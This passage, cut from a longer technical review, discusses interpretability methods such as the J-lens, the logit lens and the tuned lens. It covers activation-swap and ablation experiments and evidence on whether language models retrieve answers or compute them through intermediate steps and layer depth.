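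The average includes later positions because a model often retrieves information before using it. For example, the word "basketball" is unlikely to come immediately after the name "Michael Jordan" but may well come soon. This example is from *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic's invitation by Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Nanda points out that versions of the J-lens restricted to the current position scored only slightly better than the logit lens, so most of the measured improvement comes from the later positions.

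### Why the J-lens should anticipate less

A lens fitted to the final output reflects what usually follows when an intermediate state represents "basketball", including anything later layers derive from it. A Jacobian instead measures the effect of a tiny change to that state. As Nanda explains, this change is too small to switch on the nonlinear steps that would derive something new.

As a toy example, let x be the strength of "spider" in a model's intermediate state, and suppose that x is 1 in one context out of a hundred and 0 in all others. The later layers use x as the score for "spider", and a unit in those layers adds 3 · max(0, 2x − 1) to the score for "8". When x is 1, "spider" scores 1 and "8" scores 3, so the model outputs "8".

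A linear map fitted to these final scores raises the score for "8" by 3 when x goes from 0 to 1, and it ranks "8" first for a state with x = 1. The J-lens instead averages slopes across contexts. The slope for "spider" is 1 in every context. The slope for "8" is 6 where x is 1 and 0 elsewhere, where the unit is off, so its average is 0.06. The J-lens therefore gives "spider" a score of 1 and "8" a score of 0.06, ranking the intermediate concept above the answer.

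This protection depends on the model rarely using the concept in that way. If x were 1 in half of all contexts, the average slope for "8" would be 3, and the J-lens would skip ahead just as the fitted map does. It would also skip ahead if the later steps were linear. In the XOR example, a linear map could read the answer from the four-coordinate state. If the model's later layers apply that map, the Jacobian reproduces it, and the J-lens shows the answer as early as a tuned lens could.

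How much the J-lens anticipates also depends on how the model's states are distributed. According to Stein's lemma, a function's average slope equals the slope of its best linear fit when its inputs are normally distributed. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses a result of this type to connect the J-lens to the best linear readout, and works out how nonlinear layers and departures from normality affect the connection. When the states are close to normally distributed, the J-lens should therefore anticipate about as much as a linear fit does. The toy model's states are far from normal because "spider" is either absent or fully present.

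A Jacobian also isolates the effect of changing one vector while the rest of the prompt stays fixed. It therefore excludes the correlations that let a fitted lens predict "Paris" from a question's wording.

### Three lenses on the same prompts

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5 using six sets of prompts. Each prompt required a known intermediate concept that was neither in the prompt nor part of the expected output. The sets included two-hop facts, arithmetic, questions in other languages and rhyming couplets. A lens scored well if it ranked that concept near the top in at least one layer.

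The J-lens scored highest on all six sets, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-hop facts. The tuned lens scored lowest overall and recovered almost nothing on the couplets and a set of short passages that suggest an unnamed idea. In those two sets, the researchers read the state at a line break or a full stop, where the next token has little to do with the intermediate concept.

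In one two-hop question, the answer is "red" and the bridge entity is "Mars". The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but only fragments such as "vah" below layer 58. (The paper gives layer numbers as percentages of the model's depth.) The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards. "Mars" appeared lower in its ranked predictions at some layers, so a trajectory of top predictions would leave it out. Anyone using that trajectory to tell retrieved answers from computed ones would probably have classified this one as retrieved.

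The order reverses when the measure is agreement with the model's next-token prediction. The tuned lens agreed best at every depth, and the J-lens agreed least through most of the network. The team considers the J-lens's low agreement an advantage, since a lens that predicts the output well tends to hide the steps before it.

None of the lenses gave meaningful readings in roughly the first third of the network. The tuned lens still predicted the output better than the others there, but almost entirely because of its constant b_ℓ, which is the same for every input. This fits the earlier finding that tuned lenses return very common tokens in early layers. If these early readings come mostly from the constant, we can learn little about the question from the first part of a tuned-lens trajectory.

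### Swapping the concept between question and answer

The J-lens also gives each token a direction at each layer, namely the row of U·J_ℓ that produces its score. To swap "spider" for "ant", Gurnee and colleagues wrote the part of the state that lies along the two directions as

c_1 · v_spider + c_2 · v_ant

and replaced it with

c_2 · v_spider + c_1 · v_ant

The swap was applied at every token position across a band of layers and left the rest of the state unchanged. The model then gave "6" instead of "8" when completing the sentence about the animal that spins webs.

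They then tried 50 two-hop prompts, each time replacing the bridge entity with a random one of the same kind. A swap counted as a success only if the model's top prediction became the answer for the new entity. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping "spider" for "ant" could change the answer from "8" to "6" without a second step if each animal's direction contains some of the direction for its number of legs. To check this, the team also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which the two kinds of swap worked. If the "spider" swap worked only because of this overlap, both should take effect at the same depth. Swapping the intermediate took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, so these models seem to use the bridge entity before they have the answer.

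Another experiment tested whether the J-lens directions matter more than the rest of the model's representation of the bridge entity. For each entity, such as China, the researchers averaged the model's states over prompts that hinted at it in different ways and asked different things about it. They split this average into a J-lens part, which 25 J-lens directions could reconstruct, and a remainder. The J-lens part had only about 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, and on 6% when the researchers also held the J-lens part at its original value.

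These swaps are much better evidence of computation than a decoded word alone, because the new answer has to fit the new bridge entity. Failed swaps are harder to interpret. In related experiments, swaps failed mostly when the lens had detected the original concept only weakly. This could happen because the model skipped the bridge entity or because it represented the entity in a form the lens decodes poorly.

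### The order of steps in an arithmetic problem

Opus 4.5 completes "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49, with intermediate values of 21 and 42. In the J-lens, all three numbers were absent for about the first third of the network and then rose together. They separated around layer 71, where 21 ranked first. 42 ranked first about eight layers later, and 49 did so only at the end.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested this order without the lens. They took the average state over many prompts in which the first sum had some other value, subtracted the average over prompts in which it was 21, and added the difference at a single layer. Adding it at around layer 71 changed the answer to match the new value, but adding it at earlier or later layers did not. The same procedure worked for the product at around layer 79 and for the final value only in the last few layers. Nanda considers this significant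 support because it rules out many ways the lens itself could have produced the pattern.

Swaps on Sonnet 4.5 show that the model uses each intermediate value in the correct next operation. Replacing 21 with 63 made the model favour 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Replacing 42 with 63 made it favour 70, which is 63 + 7. If inserting 63 had merely pushed the output towards some number, it would have had the same effect both times. The lens also showed the word "doubled", and replacing it with "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7.

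The first addition left no such trace. The value 21 appeared already formed, and swapping the J-lens directions for 4 or 17 had almost no effect on the answer. The researchers conclude that this addition happens outside the part of the state that the lens can read. The readings would look the same whether the model calculated 21 there or recalled that 4 + 17 is 21, so even the paper's clearest example of computation may begin with a retrieved fact.

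### Recall without the J-lens directions

If silent reasoning depends on these directions, removing them should damage reasoning and leave simple recall intact. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Sonnet 4.5. At every token position, across a band of layers, they found the ten most active J-lens directions and set the state's component along each to zero. They excluded the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens, to avoid deleting the answer itself. They tried three bands of layers, called light, medium and heavy ablation, and as a control they removed random directions across the medium band.

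Heavy ablation cut accuracy on two-hop questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero but changed predictions on ordinary text far less. The team then compared the ablated model with the intact one and with Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, on fourteen tasks.

Even heavy ablation barely affected five tasks: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), finding the odd one out in a list, extracting an answer from a given passage, judging sentiment and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Performance on seven others fell well below that of Haiku 4.5: decoding a Caesar cipher, completing analogies, summarising, answering TriviaQA questions, two-hop reasoning, translating and writing sonnets. The remaining two tasks were versions of the same school mathematics test. Ablation reduced performance much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly, presumably because the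 written steps replaced intermediate results it would otherwise have to hold internally.

The paper classes one-step factual recall as a task that doesn't depend on the J-lens directions, but its results on recall are mixed. Ablating those directions greatly reduced performance on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer, but did less harm on MMLU, where it can succeed by recognising the right option in a list. Some trivia questions describe a person or place that the model has to identify first, which would make them more like two-hop questions. The scores don't show whether this explains the drop on TriviaQA.

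Swaps on one-step facts also worked. In prompts such as "the capital of France is", replacing the direction for "France" with the one for "China" made the model give the Chinese capital, and the same edit changed its answers about language and continent. For facts about countries, 42 of 48 such swaps succeeded. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) reports a similar result for the much smaller open model Gemma-3-4B-it. J-lens swaps changed the answer in 73% of pairs for questions about capitals and in 45% for questions about which company makes a product. Random changes of the same size succeeded at most 1% of the time.

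These results can both be true because removing a direction tests whether a lookup needs it, while swapping it tests whether the lookup responds to it. If the model also holds "France" in a form that the lens can't name, the lookup could still work after the removal and change with the swap. Either way, swapping "France", like editing it in the question, only switches the model to another stored fact. The spider result is more informative because the prompt never mentions a spider.

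The damaged and undamaged tasks also don't divide neatly into computation and retrieval. The ablation damaged translation, which relies heavily on stored word pairs, but not finding the odd one out, which requires comparing items. It seems to damage tasks in which the model has to generate content from a concept it has inferred, and to spare tasks in which it selects or classifies something in the prompt.

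### The same concept in different tasks

In the experiment with Spanish passages, the lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in four tasks, but the model used the concept in only two of them. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the language's direction for another language's across eight passages. The swap changed the answer on essentially every trial when they asked for the language or for something that depended on it. It had little effect when the model continued the passage or checked whether the passage changed language partway through. With "French" swapped in for "Spanish", the model still detected a French sentence in the Spanish text.

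*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) applied a J-lens to the open model Olmo 3 7B. It treats the lens's readings as descriptions of what a state inclines the model to say, not as evidence that the model uses the decoded information.

In the opposite case, the model uses the count of characters per line to decide where to break lines, but the lens shows no number. When the researchers asked how long the lines of a passage were, numbers appeared in the lens at twenty positions, and the model answered "46". Replacing the forties with the sixties changed the answer to "65". When they asked for the first letter of the number, the same swap changed the answer from "F" to "S". The swap did not change where the model broke its lines. Results were similar across eleven passages.

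The model needed the length of the line in all three tasks, but the lens showed the length only in the two with questions about it. The paper's explanation is that a concept enters the readable part of the state when the model has to report it or pass it to an operation the prompt specifies, while a well-practised operation can take the information directly from elsewhere.

### Concepts the lens cannot name

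The J-lens has directions only for single tokens, so a concept whose name takes several tokens shows up as fragments at best. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photo", which could stand for photoperiodism or something else. Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-lens showed only "phot" on a question whose bridge entity was photosynthesis. They also found that swapping the first fragments of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" did not change the nationality the model gave for the composer.

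The researchers built an extension, the template lens, for about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude wrote passages that lead up to it and stop just before it. The researchers averaged the model's states at the ends of these passages and derived a direction that distinguishes them from the states for other words. This lens identified "photosynthesis" directly, and its Beethoven swap changed the answer from "Russian" to "German". It worked about equally well for bridge entities of one to four tokens, whereas the J-lens got sharply worse with longer ones. But in early layers the template lens sometimes skipped ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does, which the J-lens was meant to avoid. This does not surprise the researchers, because the template lens is also a linear predictor of the output.

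Even some single-token words are hard to read with the J-lens. Zahedi and colleagues tried swaps on prompts that asked Gemma for antonyms or French translations, and at most 7% succeeded. Replacing the word's whole vector with one from a prompt about another word changed the answer in 80 to 88% of cases, so the information was present and the model used it. The J-lens ranked a country first or second at the country's own token from layer 1 on, but at layer 4 it ranked the words in the antonym and translation prompts only about 200th. Words with more dictionary senses tended to rank lower. The researchers attribute this to the averaging. A country's name has much the same effect in every text, but the effect of a word like "flat", which has 24 senses, varies between texts, and averaging mixes these different effects.

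The lens also works poorly for small numbers. In the experiment that swapped "France" for "China", Gurnee and colleagues also swapped number words in prompts about relations between numbers. None of the 48 swaps succeeded at normal strength. The model may work with small numbers in a part of the state that the lens doesn't read, or it may represent them along different directions from those for the number tokens. Nanda adds that many models split numbers into separate digits, so an intermediate such as 22 has no token of its own. A lens might therefore miss 140 and 28 even in a model that forms them when computing 7 × 24.

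Early layers pose a similar problem. For Sonnet 4.5, the lens is useful from about layer 38 to layer 92. Gurnee and colleagues could not say whether earlier layers lack nameable concepts or the lens fails to detect them. The lens is at least partly responsible, because a modified version shows some concepts at much earlier layers. This version treats normalisation factors as constants in the backward calculation and simplifies the feed-forward blocks in a similar way. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, it shows "Japan" at the word "sushi" by layer 2, while the ordinary J-lens doesn't show it until layer 14.

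### Tests on other models

Most of the main experiments used Anthropic's own models, so replications on other models matter. Nanda and two junior researchers built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 64 layers, from 25 sequences of text. They had to write new test prompts suited to the model. The tests with other languages and misspelled words replicated, but those with arithmetic and rhyming couplets did not. Nanda thinks the failures could be due to mistakes in the replication or to Qwen being a weaker model.

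The two-hop result is the most important one here. Swapping the bridge entity at first seemed to have a weak effect on the answer, but swapping the answer directly worked better throughout, so the experiment gave no evidence that the model had used the bridge entity first. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. Given a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might derive a general representation of "Frenchness" from "champagne" and, in parallel, represent that the answer should be a capital. Adding the two could give "Paris" without a separate step through "France". Swapping "France" for another country would still change the answer, because it would replace the Frenchness.

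The earlier effect of intermediate swaps counts against this explanation in Claude, but the explanation remains plausible for Qwen. A successful swap shows that the model's answer depends on something the two concepts share. Showing that one comes before the other also requires comparing the layers at which the two swaps work.

In an independent test on GPT-2, the J-lens usually ranked the model's next token lower than the logit lens did. This happened at all 11 layers tested in the smallest version (124 million parameters) and at 22 of 23 layers in the next size up (355 million). Fitting the smaller model's J-lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 made almost no difference.

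The J-lens also predicts the next token badly in Claude, so next-token prediction is a poor test of it. Its worse performance at predicting the tokens one to five places further ahead is harder to explain, since the average over later positions should have helped. But the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, and the test did not cover unspoken intermediate concepts, which such a small model may form few of. The result is a good reason to compare lenses on each new model before trusting one, but it is weak evidence about two-hop questions in models hundreds of times larger.

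Nanda accepts the paper's main claim, that models keep some intermediate results in a readable working memory, but expects the J-lens to be more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. The lens will miss some concepts and show others that play no part in the computation. Nanda expects these errors to matter more for swaps and ablations than for simple readings, because an intervention also adds or removes any error in the direction.

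### When no intermediate appears

How strongly a missing intermediate suggests retrieval depends on how often the lens misses intermediates that the model uses. Suppose the lens shows no intermediate for 95% of retrieved answers and 30% of computed ones. A blank reading then multiplies the odds of retrieval by 0.95 / 0.30, or about 3, which is useful but far from conclusive. If the lens missed every intermediate of the relevant kind, the factor would be 0.95, and a blank reading would be almost no evidence either way.

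The real miss rate varies widely. It is probably low for the names of countries in a large model, and close to 100% for line lengths while the model is breaking lines. For most tasks, nobody has measured it. Testing the lens first on a question that requires the model to report the concept is not a sufficient safeguard. In the line-length experiment, the lens showed the number when the model had to report it but missed it when the model only used it.

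A reading can also miss an intermediate concept because it is taken at the wrong token position. Zahedi and colleagues tested Gemma on questions about world capitals and found that, at the last position, the capital appeared no later than the country in 77% of cases, as it would if the model had memorised a direct link from city to capital. But swapping the country at the earlier position where the city is named redirected the answer in 98% of pairs. The model did use the country, but at a position that the final token's trajectory doesn't include.

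A missing intermediate is therefore weak evidence of retrieval. It usually shows only that, if the model did compute the answer, it did so in a form or place the lens didn't cover. An intermediate that appears is more informative, provided the prompt doesn't name it, swapping it produces the matching new answer, and the swap works at earlier layers than swapping the answer itself.

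## Whether an answer that settles early is a remembered one

The layer at which an answer settles is an imperfect sign of whether the model retrieved or computed it. This test is simpler than looking for an intermediate concept, which requires a researcher to know which concept to expect and have a lens that can decode it. A retrieved answer should appear in an early layer and persist through the later ones, because nothing else has to happen first, while a computed answer should appear only after the layers that form the intermediate results. Research on memorised text gives this idea some support, but models also settle early on common words that they could predict without the prompt, and they often settle late on plain facts.

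### Measuring when a prediction settles

Belrose and colleagues define the prediction depth of a prompt as the number of layers after which the model's top prediction stops changing. If v_ℓ is the top token that a lens decodes at layer ℓ of a model with L layers, the prediction depth is the smallest ℓ for which

v_ℓ = v_(ℓ+1) = … = v_L

Suppose a ten-layer model completes the sentence about the animal that spins webs. A lens shows that its top prediction is "the" at layers 1 and 2, "8" at layer 3, "six" at layers 4 and 5, and "8" from layer 6 onwards. The prediction depth is 6, although "8" was first the top prediction at layer 3. If the probability of "8" is only 5% at layer 6 and doesn't reach 90% until layer 9, a measure that compares whole probability distributions could put the settling point at 9.

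Researchers use all three kinds of measure. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) calls prediction depth "settling depth" and treats a token as late if it settles in the last quarter of the layers. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, use the first layer where the decoded distribution comes close enough to the final one. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* mainly reports the first layer where the eventual token ranks first, and finds similar patterns with the layer from which it stays first. Two studies can therefore report different settling layers for the same answer in the same model.

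To check that prediction depth measures something real, Belrose and colleagues compared it with how late in training a model learns an example. They counted an example as learned from the training step after which the model's top prediction for it never changed. They used 143 training checkpoints of Pythia 12B and decoded the final checkpoint's layers with the tuned lens. On all eleven multiple-choice tasks they reported, predictions for questions the model learned later also tended to settle in later layers. The rank correlation ranged from 0.156 on RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, to 0.660 on PiQA, a test of practical common sense. With the logit lens, the correlation was lower on eight of the tasks and negative on two of those.

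This correlation suggests that prediction depth tracks difficulty, which is different from whether the model retrieves or computes the answer. A model may learn the capital of a tiny country late in training and settle on it in a late layer, although the answer is a stored fact. It may learn early in training that 2 + 3 is 5 and settle on the answer in an early layer, whether it recalls the sum or calculates it. The correlation can hold even when the model is usually wrong. It was 0.498 on LogiQA, a set of four-option logic questions on which Pythia scored 21.4%, worse than guessing.

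### Memorised idioms and passages

Idioms are good for studying recall because nobody can derive "milk" from the meaning of "crying over spilt". Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, collected 814 English idioms of at least four words. They left out idioms whose last word could be guessed by other models from a fragment, or was close in meaning to an earlier word, as in "raining cats and dogs". They counted an idiom as memorised if the model under study completed it correctly. GPT-2 large completed 392 of them correctly.

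They then decoded each layer with a version of the logit lens. In GPT-2 large, which has 36 layers, the last word of a memorised idiom started at about rank 3,000 in the vocabulary and climbed to the top by around layer 20. Its probability stayed below 0.1 until then, and afterwards rose steeply to more than 0.6 at the output. The two phases were much less distinct for idioms the model got wrong and for snippets of Wikipedia, where the final probability was about 0.2. Simple classifiers that used ranks and probabilities from all the layers distinguished memorised predictions from the others with 77 to 85% accuracy in the four models tested. Classifiers that used only the output did worse.

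By the ranking, then, these idioms settled a little past the middle of the network, and by their probability they settled near the end.

Haviv and colleagues also tested which layers the model needs for recall. While GPT-2 medium completed 100 memorised idioms, they switched off most of the feed-forward units in up to three consecutive layers. In the lowest layers, this often changed the predicted word. The effect shrank quickly over the first ten of the 24 layers, and in the upper layers the word rarely changed. This is causal evidence that recall depends on early layers. But the team tested only memorised idioms, so the experiment doesn't show that other predictions depend less on those layers.

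The same model went through the same two phases when it correctly completed 786 facts, and the answer became its top prediction at around layer 16. The model therefore seems to process facts and idioms in a similar way.

The main weakness of this evidence is that neither comparison group consisted of correct answers that the model had worked out. One group was idioms that the model got wrong, and the other was random snippets of Wikipedia. The model is unsure of its predictions in both groups, and the snippets usually have many acceptable continuations. Haviv and colleagues attribute the higher final probability of memorised idioms partly to their having only one correct ending. A multiplication also has only one correct result, so a computed answer could show the same steep rise.

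Newer models may not need recall to do well with idioms. In *Memorization or Reasoning?* (2025), Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-v3 did well on questions about Chinese idioms they had not memorised. However, inference can help more with understanding an idiom than with supplying its last word.

*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) is a larger comparison that looks at whole passages, using six families of models with public training data. Each model received 32 tokens from a training document and continued the text. A passage counted as memorised if all of the next 32 tokens matched the document, and as unmemorised if none did. With the logit lens, probabilities for both kinds of passage rose slowly through the early layers and then jumped in the late ones. Memorised tokens had a clear lead in the later layers and became predictable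 well before the final layer.

This supports a weak version of the proposal. Memorised tokens became predictable sooner on average, but the late jump doesn't indicate computation, because recited text shows it too. The comparison group is again text the models failed to reproduce, rather than answers they worked out. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports a similar contrast on a contaminated benchmark, where leaked answers appeared in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Math but only in the last few layers of two control models.

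Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about where memory is stored. They bypassed attention in one layer at a time, so that each position in that layer could use only its own vector. In GPT-Neo 1.3B, which has 24 layers, bypassing attention in one of about the last six sharply reduced verbatim recitation of training text but hardly affected scores on standard benchmarks. Bypassing it in an early layer also stopped recitation, but the model could no longer write coherent sentences. The pattern held in Pythia models, although larger models recited more despite the intervention.

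One explanation, from *Guess or Recall?* (2025), is that a model seems to recall only some of the tokens in a memorised passage from cues in the prompt, and its upper layers fill each gap using the few tokens just before it. Recitation would then be partly retrieval and partly ordinary local prediction. The strict test probably adds to the effect. A match in GPT-Neo had to cover 50 tokens, so if bypassing a layer spoiled each token with a probability of only 2%, the model would reproduce all 50 just 36% of the time (0.98^50).

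Haviv and colleagues measured a single word and disabled feed-forward units, while Menta and colleagues measured long passages and disabled attention, so both results can be right. Together they make it unlikely that a model completes all recall in its early layers.

### Early guesses and late facts

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* gives stronger reasons to doubt the proposal. The researchers applied the tuned lens to GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They first had the models continue Wikipedia passages. The top predictions in early layers came mostly from a tiny set of common tokens. In Pythia, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer, but only about a third at the last.

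The model later replaced almost 80% of these guesses. When the first layer's top token was not among the thousand most frequent, the model replaced it nearly every time.

Early guesses that last to the final layer make it hard to treat early settling as recall. If about a fifth of the early guesses match the final prediction, then at roughly 15% of all positions Pythia ends on a very common token that was already on top after one layer. At that depth the model has combined hardly any information from the passage, so it can't have retrieved anything specific to it. It may simply have started from "the" in a place where "the" turned out to be correct. The guess may also come from the tuned lens's constant term rather than the model's state.

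A word's part of speech also has a large effect on timing. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which have 32 layers each, determiners such as "the" first became the top-ranked prediction at around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so at close to layer 20.

Factual answers settled comparatively late. When a correct answer was a single token, it first became the top prediction at about layer 15 in Pythia and layer 20 in Llama 3. When a correct answer had several tokens, the first one reached the top at about layer 25 in both models. For three-token answers, such as "New York City" as the location of the Statue of Liberty, the first, second and third tokens reached the top in Pythia at layers 27, 20 and 12 on average. A rule that counts anything settling before layer 16 as retrieved would classify "City" as remembered and "New" as computed, although both belong to one recalled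 name.

The researchers suggest that the first token is harder because the model has to anticipate the rest of the answer when it chooses how to begin. Later tokens may also be easy because the earlier ones make them likely, as "New" makes "York" likely whatever the question was. The averages come from different sets of prompts (409 for the first token of a three-token answer in Pythia, 924 for the third), so the exact gaps between them may not be reliable. When the models recalled a wrong fact, multi-token answers no longer took more layers than single-token ones, but later tokens still mostly appeared in earlier layers than the first.

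Multiple-choice questions add a stage. The valid options, such as A, B, C and D on MMLU, rose to the top of the ranking over roughly the first half of the network, and the later layers then selected one. The paper calls this second stage reasoning, but a model that had memorised the answer would also have to match it to a letter.

A patching experiment confirmed the two stages without using the lens. The researchers took the vector at the answer position while a model judged the sentiment of a review, and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered an MMLU question. After a patch in an early layer, the model still answered with one of the four letters, but after a patch in a later layer it answered "positive" or "negative". The layer where this switch happened agreed well with the layer where the tuned lens first showed only valid options at the top, except in Llama 3 8B. In that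 model, invalid options such as "neutral" and lowercase letters stayed near the top, which pushed the lens's estimate to a later layer. The experiment is good evidence about when the type of answer is fixed in the vector, but it doesn't show whether the model then recalls the right option or works it out.

The researchers also ran an early-exit check, in which they stopped at an intermediate layer, decoded its state and counted how often the result matched the final prediction. At layer 10, a match was almost twice as likely for function words and punctuation as for nouns, verbs and adjectives. In answers of several tokens, the later tokens also matched at earlier layers. These results show how often one could skip the remaining layers, but the check also used the tuned lens for decoding, so unlike patching, it does not independently support the lens's readings.

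### Whether harder problems use more layers

The other half of the proposal is that computed answers settle late. Chen, Peng and colleagues take a similar view, and call tokens that settle in roughly the last 15% of the layers "deep-thinking tokens". In a sample response from GPT-OSS-120B, words such as "and" and "is" settled early, while results after "+" and "=" settled late. Across eight model variants and four sets of hard mathematics and science problems, responses with a larger share of these tokens tended to be more accurate, with an average correlation of 0.687. But each correlation was calculated from only five groups of responses, and they range from −0.657 to 0.976. Responses with more late-settling tokens might also just contain more formulas and fewer connecting words.

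If late layers are where the extra work happens, harder problems should use them more. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested this on Llama 3.1 70B and other models with a measure that doesn't depend on decoding words. They skipped one layer at a time for the earlier tokens of a text and measured how much this changed the work of the later layers at the tokens that followed. From the size e_ℓ of that effect for each layer ℓ, they calculated a depth score,

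d = Σ_ℓ ℓ · e_ℓ / Σ_ℓ e_ℓ

which is the average layer number weighted by importance. In a four-layer model with importances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the score is 2. If the importances come in the opposite order, it is 3.

The depth score did not rise with difficulty across the five levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. It also did not rise with the number of hops in questions from MQuAKE, a collection of facts that researchers combine into chains. Both comparisons used 20 random examples for each level or number of hops.

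In another experiment, they replaced the vector at one token position with an uninformative average, layer by layer, to see up to which layer the model needed that token. On an arithmetic problem, Llama 3.1 8B needed all the numbers until about the middle of the network, and it did not need the numbers for later steps through more layers than the numbers for earlier steps. They also found that the second half of the layers had little influence on later tokens and mostly adjusted the probabilities for the current one.

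Csordás and colleagues conclude that these models don't solve a problem in parts and combine the results in successive layers. That goes further than their data, since a measure of influence on later tokens can miss a step that matters only for the current token. If a model turns "spider" into "8" at the last position, the step may barely affect anything after "8". In the J-lens experiments on Claude Opus 4.5, arithmetic results also took effect in order, at different depths, although Opus is a different model and may work differently. The limit isn't inherent in transformers, since small ones that Csordás's team trained from scratch on mathematics problems did use more layers for later steps.

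Other measures give mixed results. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found that models used about the same depth on everyday language questions, school mathematics and competition problems. It also found that models trained to write long chains of reasoning used no more of their depth than the models they were trained from. *Skip a Layer or Loop it?* (2025) searched for the best layers to skip or repeat on a given task, and found that harder tasks drew on the layers more evenly, especially in its 8B model, rather than simply relying more on later layers.

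The measurements of Csordás and colleagues are compatible with those in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* Csordás and colleagues compared problems of different difficulty and measured which layers affect later processing, while the other paper compares different kinds of token and reports when a lens can read the prediction. A model could run every layer in much the same way for all problems and still have "the" readable at layer 5 and "New" at layer 27. The interpretations do conflict, since Csordás and colleagues say that models apply a fixed amount of processing and the other paper says that they use more depth for harder tasks. Neither set of results shows whether a particular answer was retrieved.

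Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, ran a cleaner test of the link between difficulty and depth. They generated short stories about invented families and asked the model how two people were related, which requires combining between two and ten stated relations. The answer is always one token, such as "grandson", so an average over many easy tokens can't hide a difference. The model can't answer by recalling facts about the people, because they exist only in the story.

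In all the models, the logit lens gave family words high probability from about two-thirds of the way through the network. In several of the larger models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the correct answer began to emerge several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. In most of the smaller models, it emerged at about the same layer for all lengths. Patching showed that models generally used more layers to combine information for longer chains. Further training on the task made this adaptation clearer, particularly when the researchers did not try to preserve the model's other language abilities.

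These results partly contradict those of Csordás and colleagues, and the stricter design makes them more convincing for one-token answers. But they come from comparing longer computations with shorter ones, so they don't show that computed answers settle later than recalled ones. The answer to a two-step family problem could well settle before the answer to a question about an obscure fact.

### What else changes the settling layer

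Token frequency can produce the expected difference on its own, since a lens may show an answer early just because it is a common word. Chen, Han and Miyao found that unmemorised passages tended to contain rarer tokens than memorised ones, which could be part of why the memorised ones became predictable sooner. Frequency seems to matter less in the study of idioms, where it correlated only weakly with a word's starting rank.

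A stored fact may also settle late because of the answer format. If a multiple-choice question asks for the capital of France, a model that retrieves "Paris" still has to find the matching letter. A default answer can also make a computed answer look remembered. In the sentiment task, Pythia 6.9B on average ranked "positive" above "negative" until the last layer. With a default like that, the answer can appear to settle early for a favourable review and late for an unfavourable one, even if the model judges both in the same way.

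A token's position in the response also affects how early it settles. In the example from GPT-OSS-120B, the answer "13" settled late when the model first produced it and appeared in earlier layers when the model repeated it. The second "13" may be little more than a copy. But copies don't always settle early: in GPT-2, the logit lens showed the repeated word "plasma" only in the last layers.

The layer at which an answer settles is hard to compare between models of different sizes. Csordás and colleagues fitted linear maps between the layers of Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 14B, and found that layers at the same relative depth matched best. The larger model seems to spread similar processing over more layers, so an answer might settle at layer 15 of a 30-layer model and at layer 30 of a 60-layer one even if both models found it the same way. Relative depth is therefore a better measure than layer number,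 but it doesn't remove every effect of size. In the family-story experiment, only larger models settled sooner on easier problems. The smaller models were also bad at the task, so they may have shown no difference only because they weren't solving it.

A fair test would hold all four of these constant and vary only the process. For example, "The number of hours in a week is" and "7 × 24 =" both lead to 168, so a researcher could compare the same token, in the same format and position, in one model. None of the studies above makes this kind of comparison. Even then, a later answer to the multiplication would not show that the model computed it, because the product may have appeared less often in the training data than the fact about weeks. The model may also have memorised 7 × 24, or it may work out the hours in a week by multiplying.

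## Two-hop questions: whether the middle step appears before the answer

If a model answers a two-hop question by combining two facts, the bridge entity (the answer to the first hop) should appear before the final answer, whereas a stored answer should appear without it. This order should be a more direct sign of computation than the layer at which the answer settles. One small model, trained on fully known data, fits these predictions well. Pretrained models fit them less well, because a model can form a bridge entity without using it, or use one that a lens doesn't show.

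### A model trained on invented facts

Nobody knows exactly which two-hop answers an ordinary language model has memorised. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, avoided this problem by training an 8-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts. They made up 2,000 entities and 200 relations and linked them at random into 40,000 facts. With names in place of their meaningless symbols, one fact might be (Ada, boss) → Ben and another (Ben, neighbour) → Cleo. The two-hop question (Ada, boss, neighbour) means "Who is the neighbour of Ada's boss?" Ben is the bridge entity and Cleo is the answer.

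The training data contained all 40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-hop questions with their answers. These questions used only 95% of the facts (the practised facts). The other 5% (the isolated facts) appeared in training only as single facts. The practised facts can form roughly 720,000 two-hop questions, so most of those questions were not in the training data.

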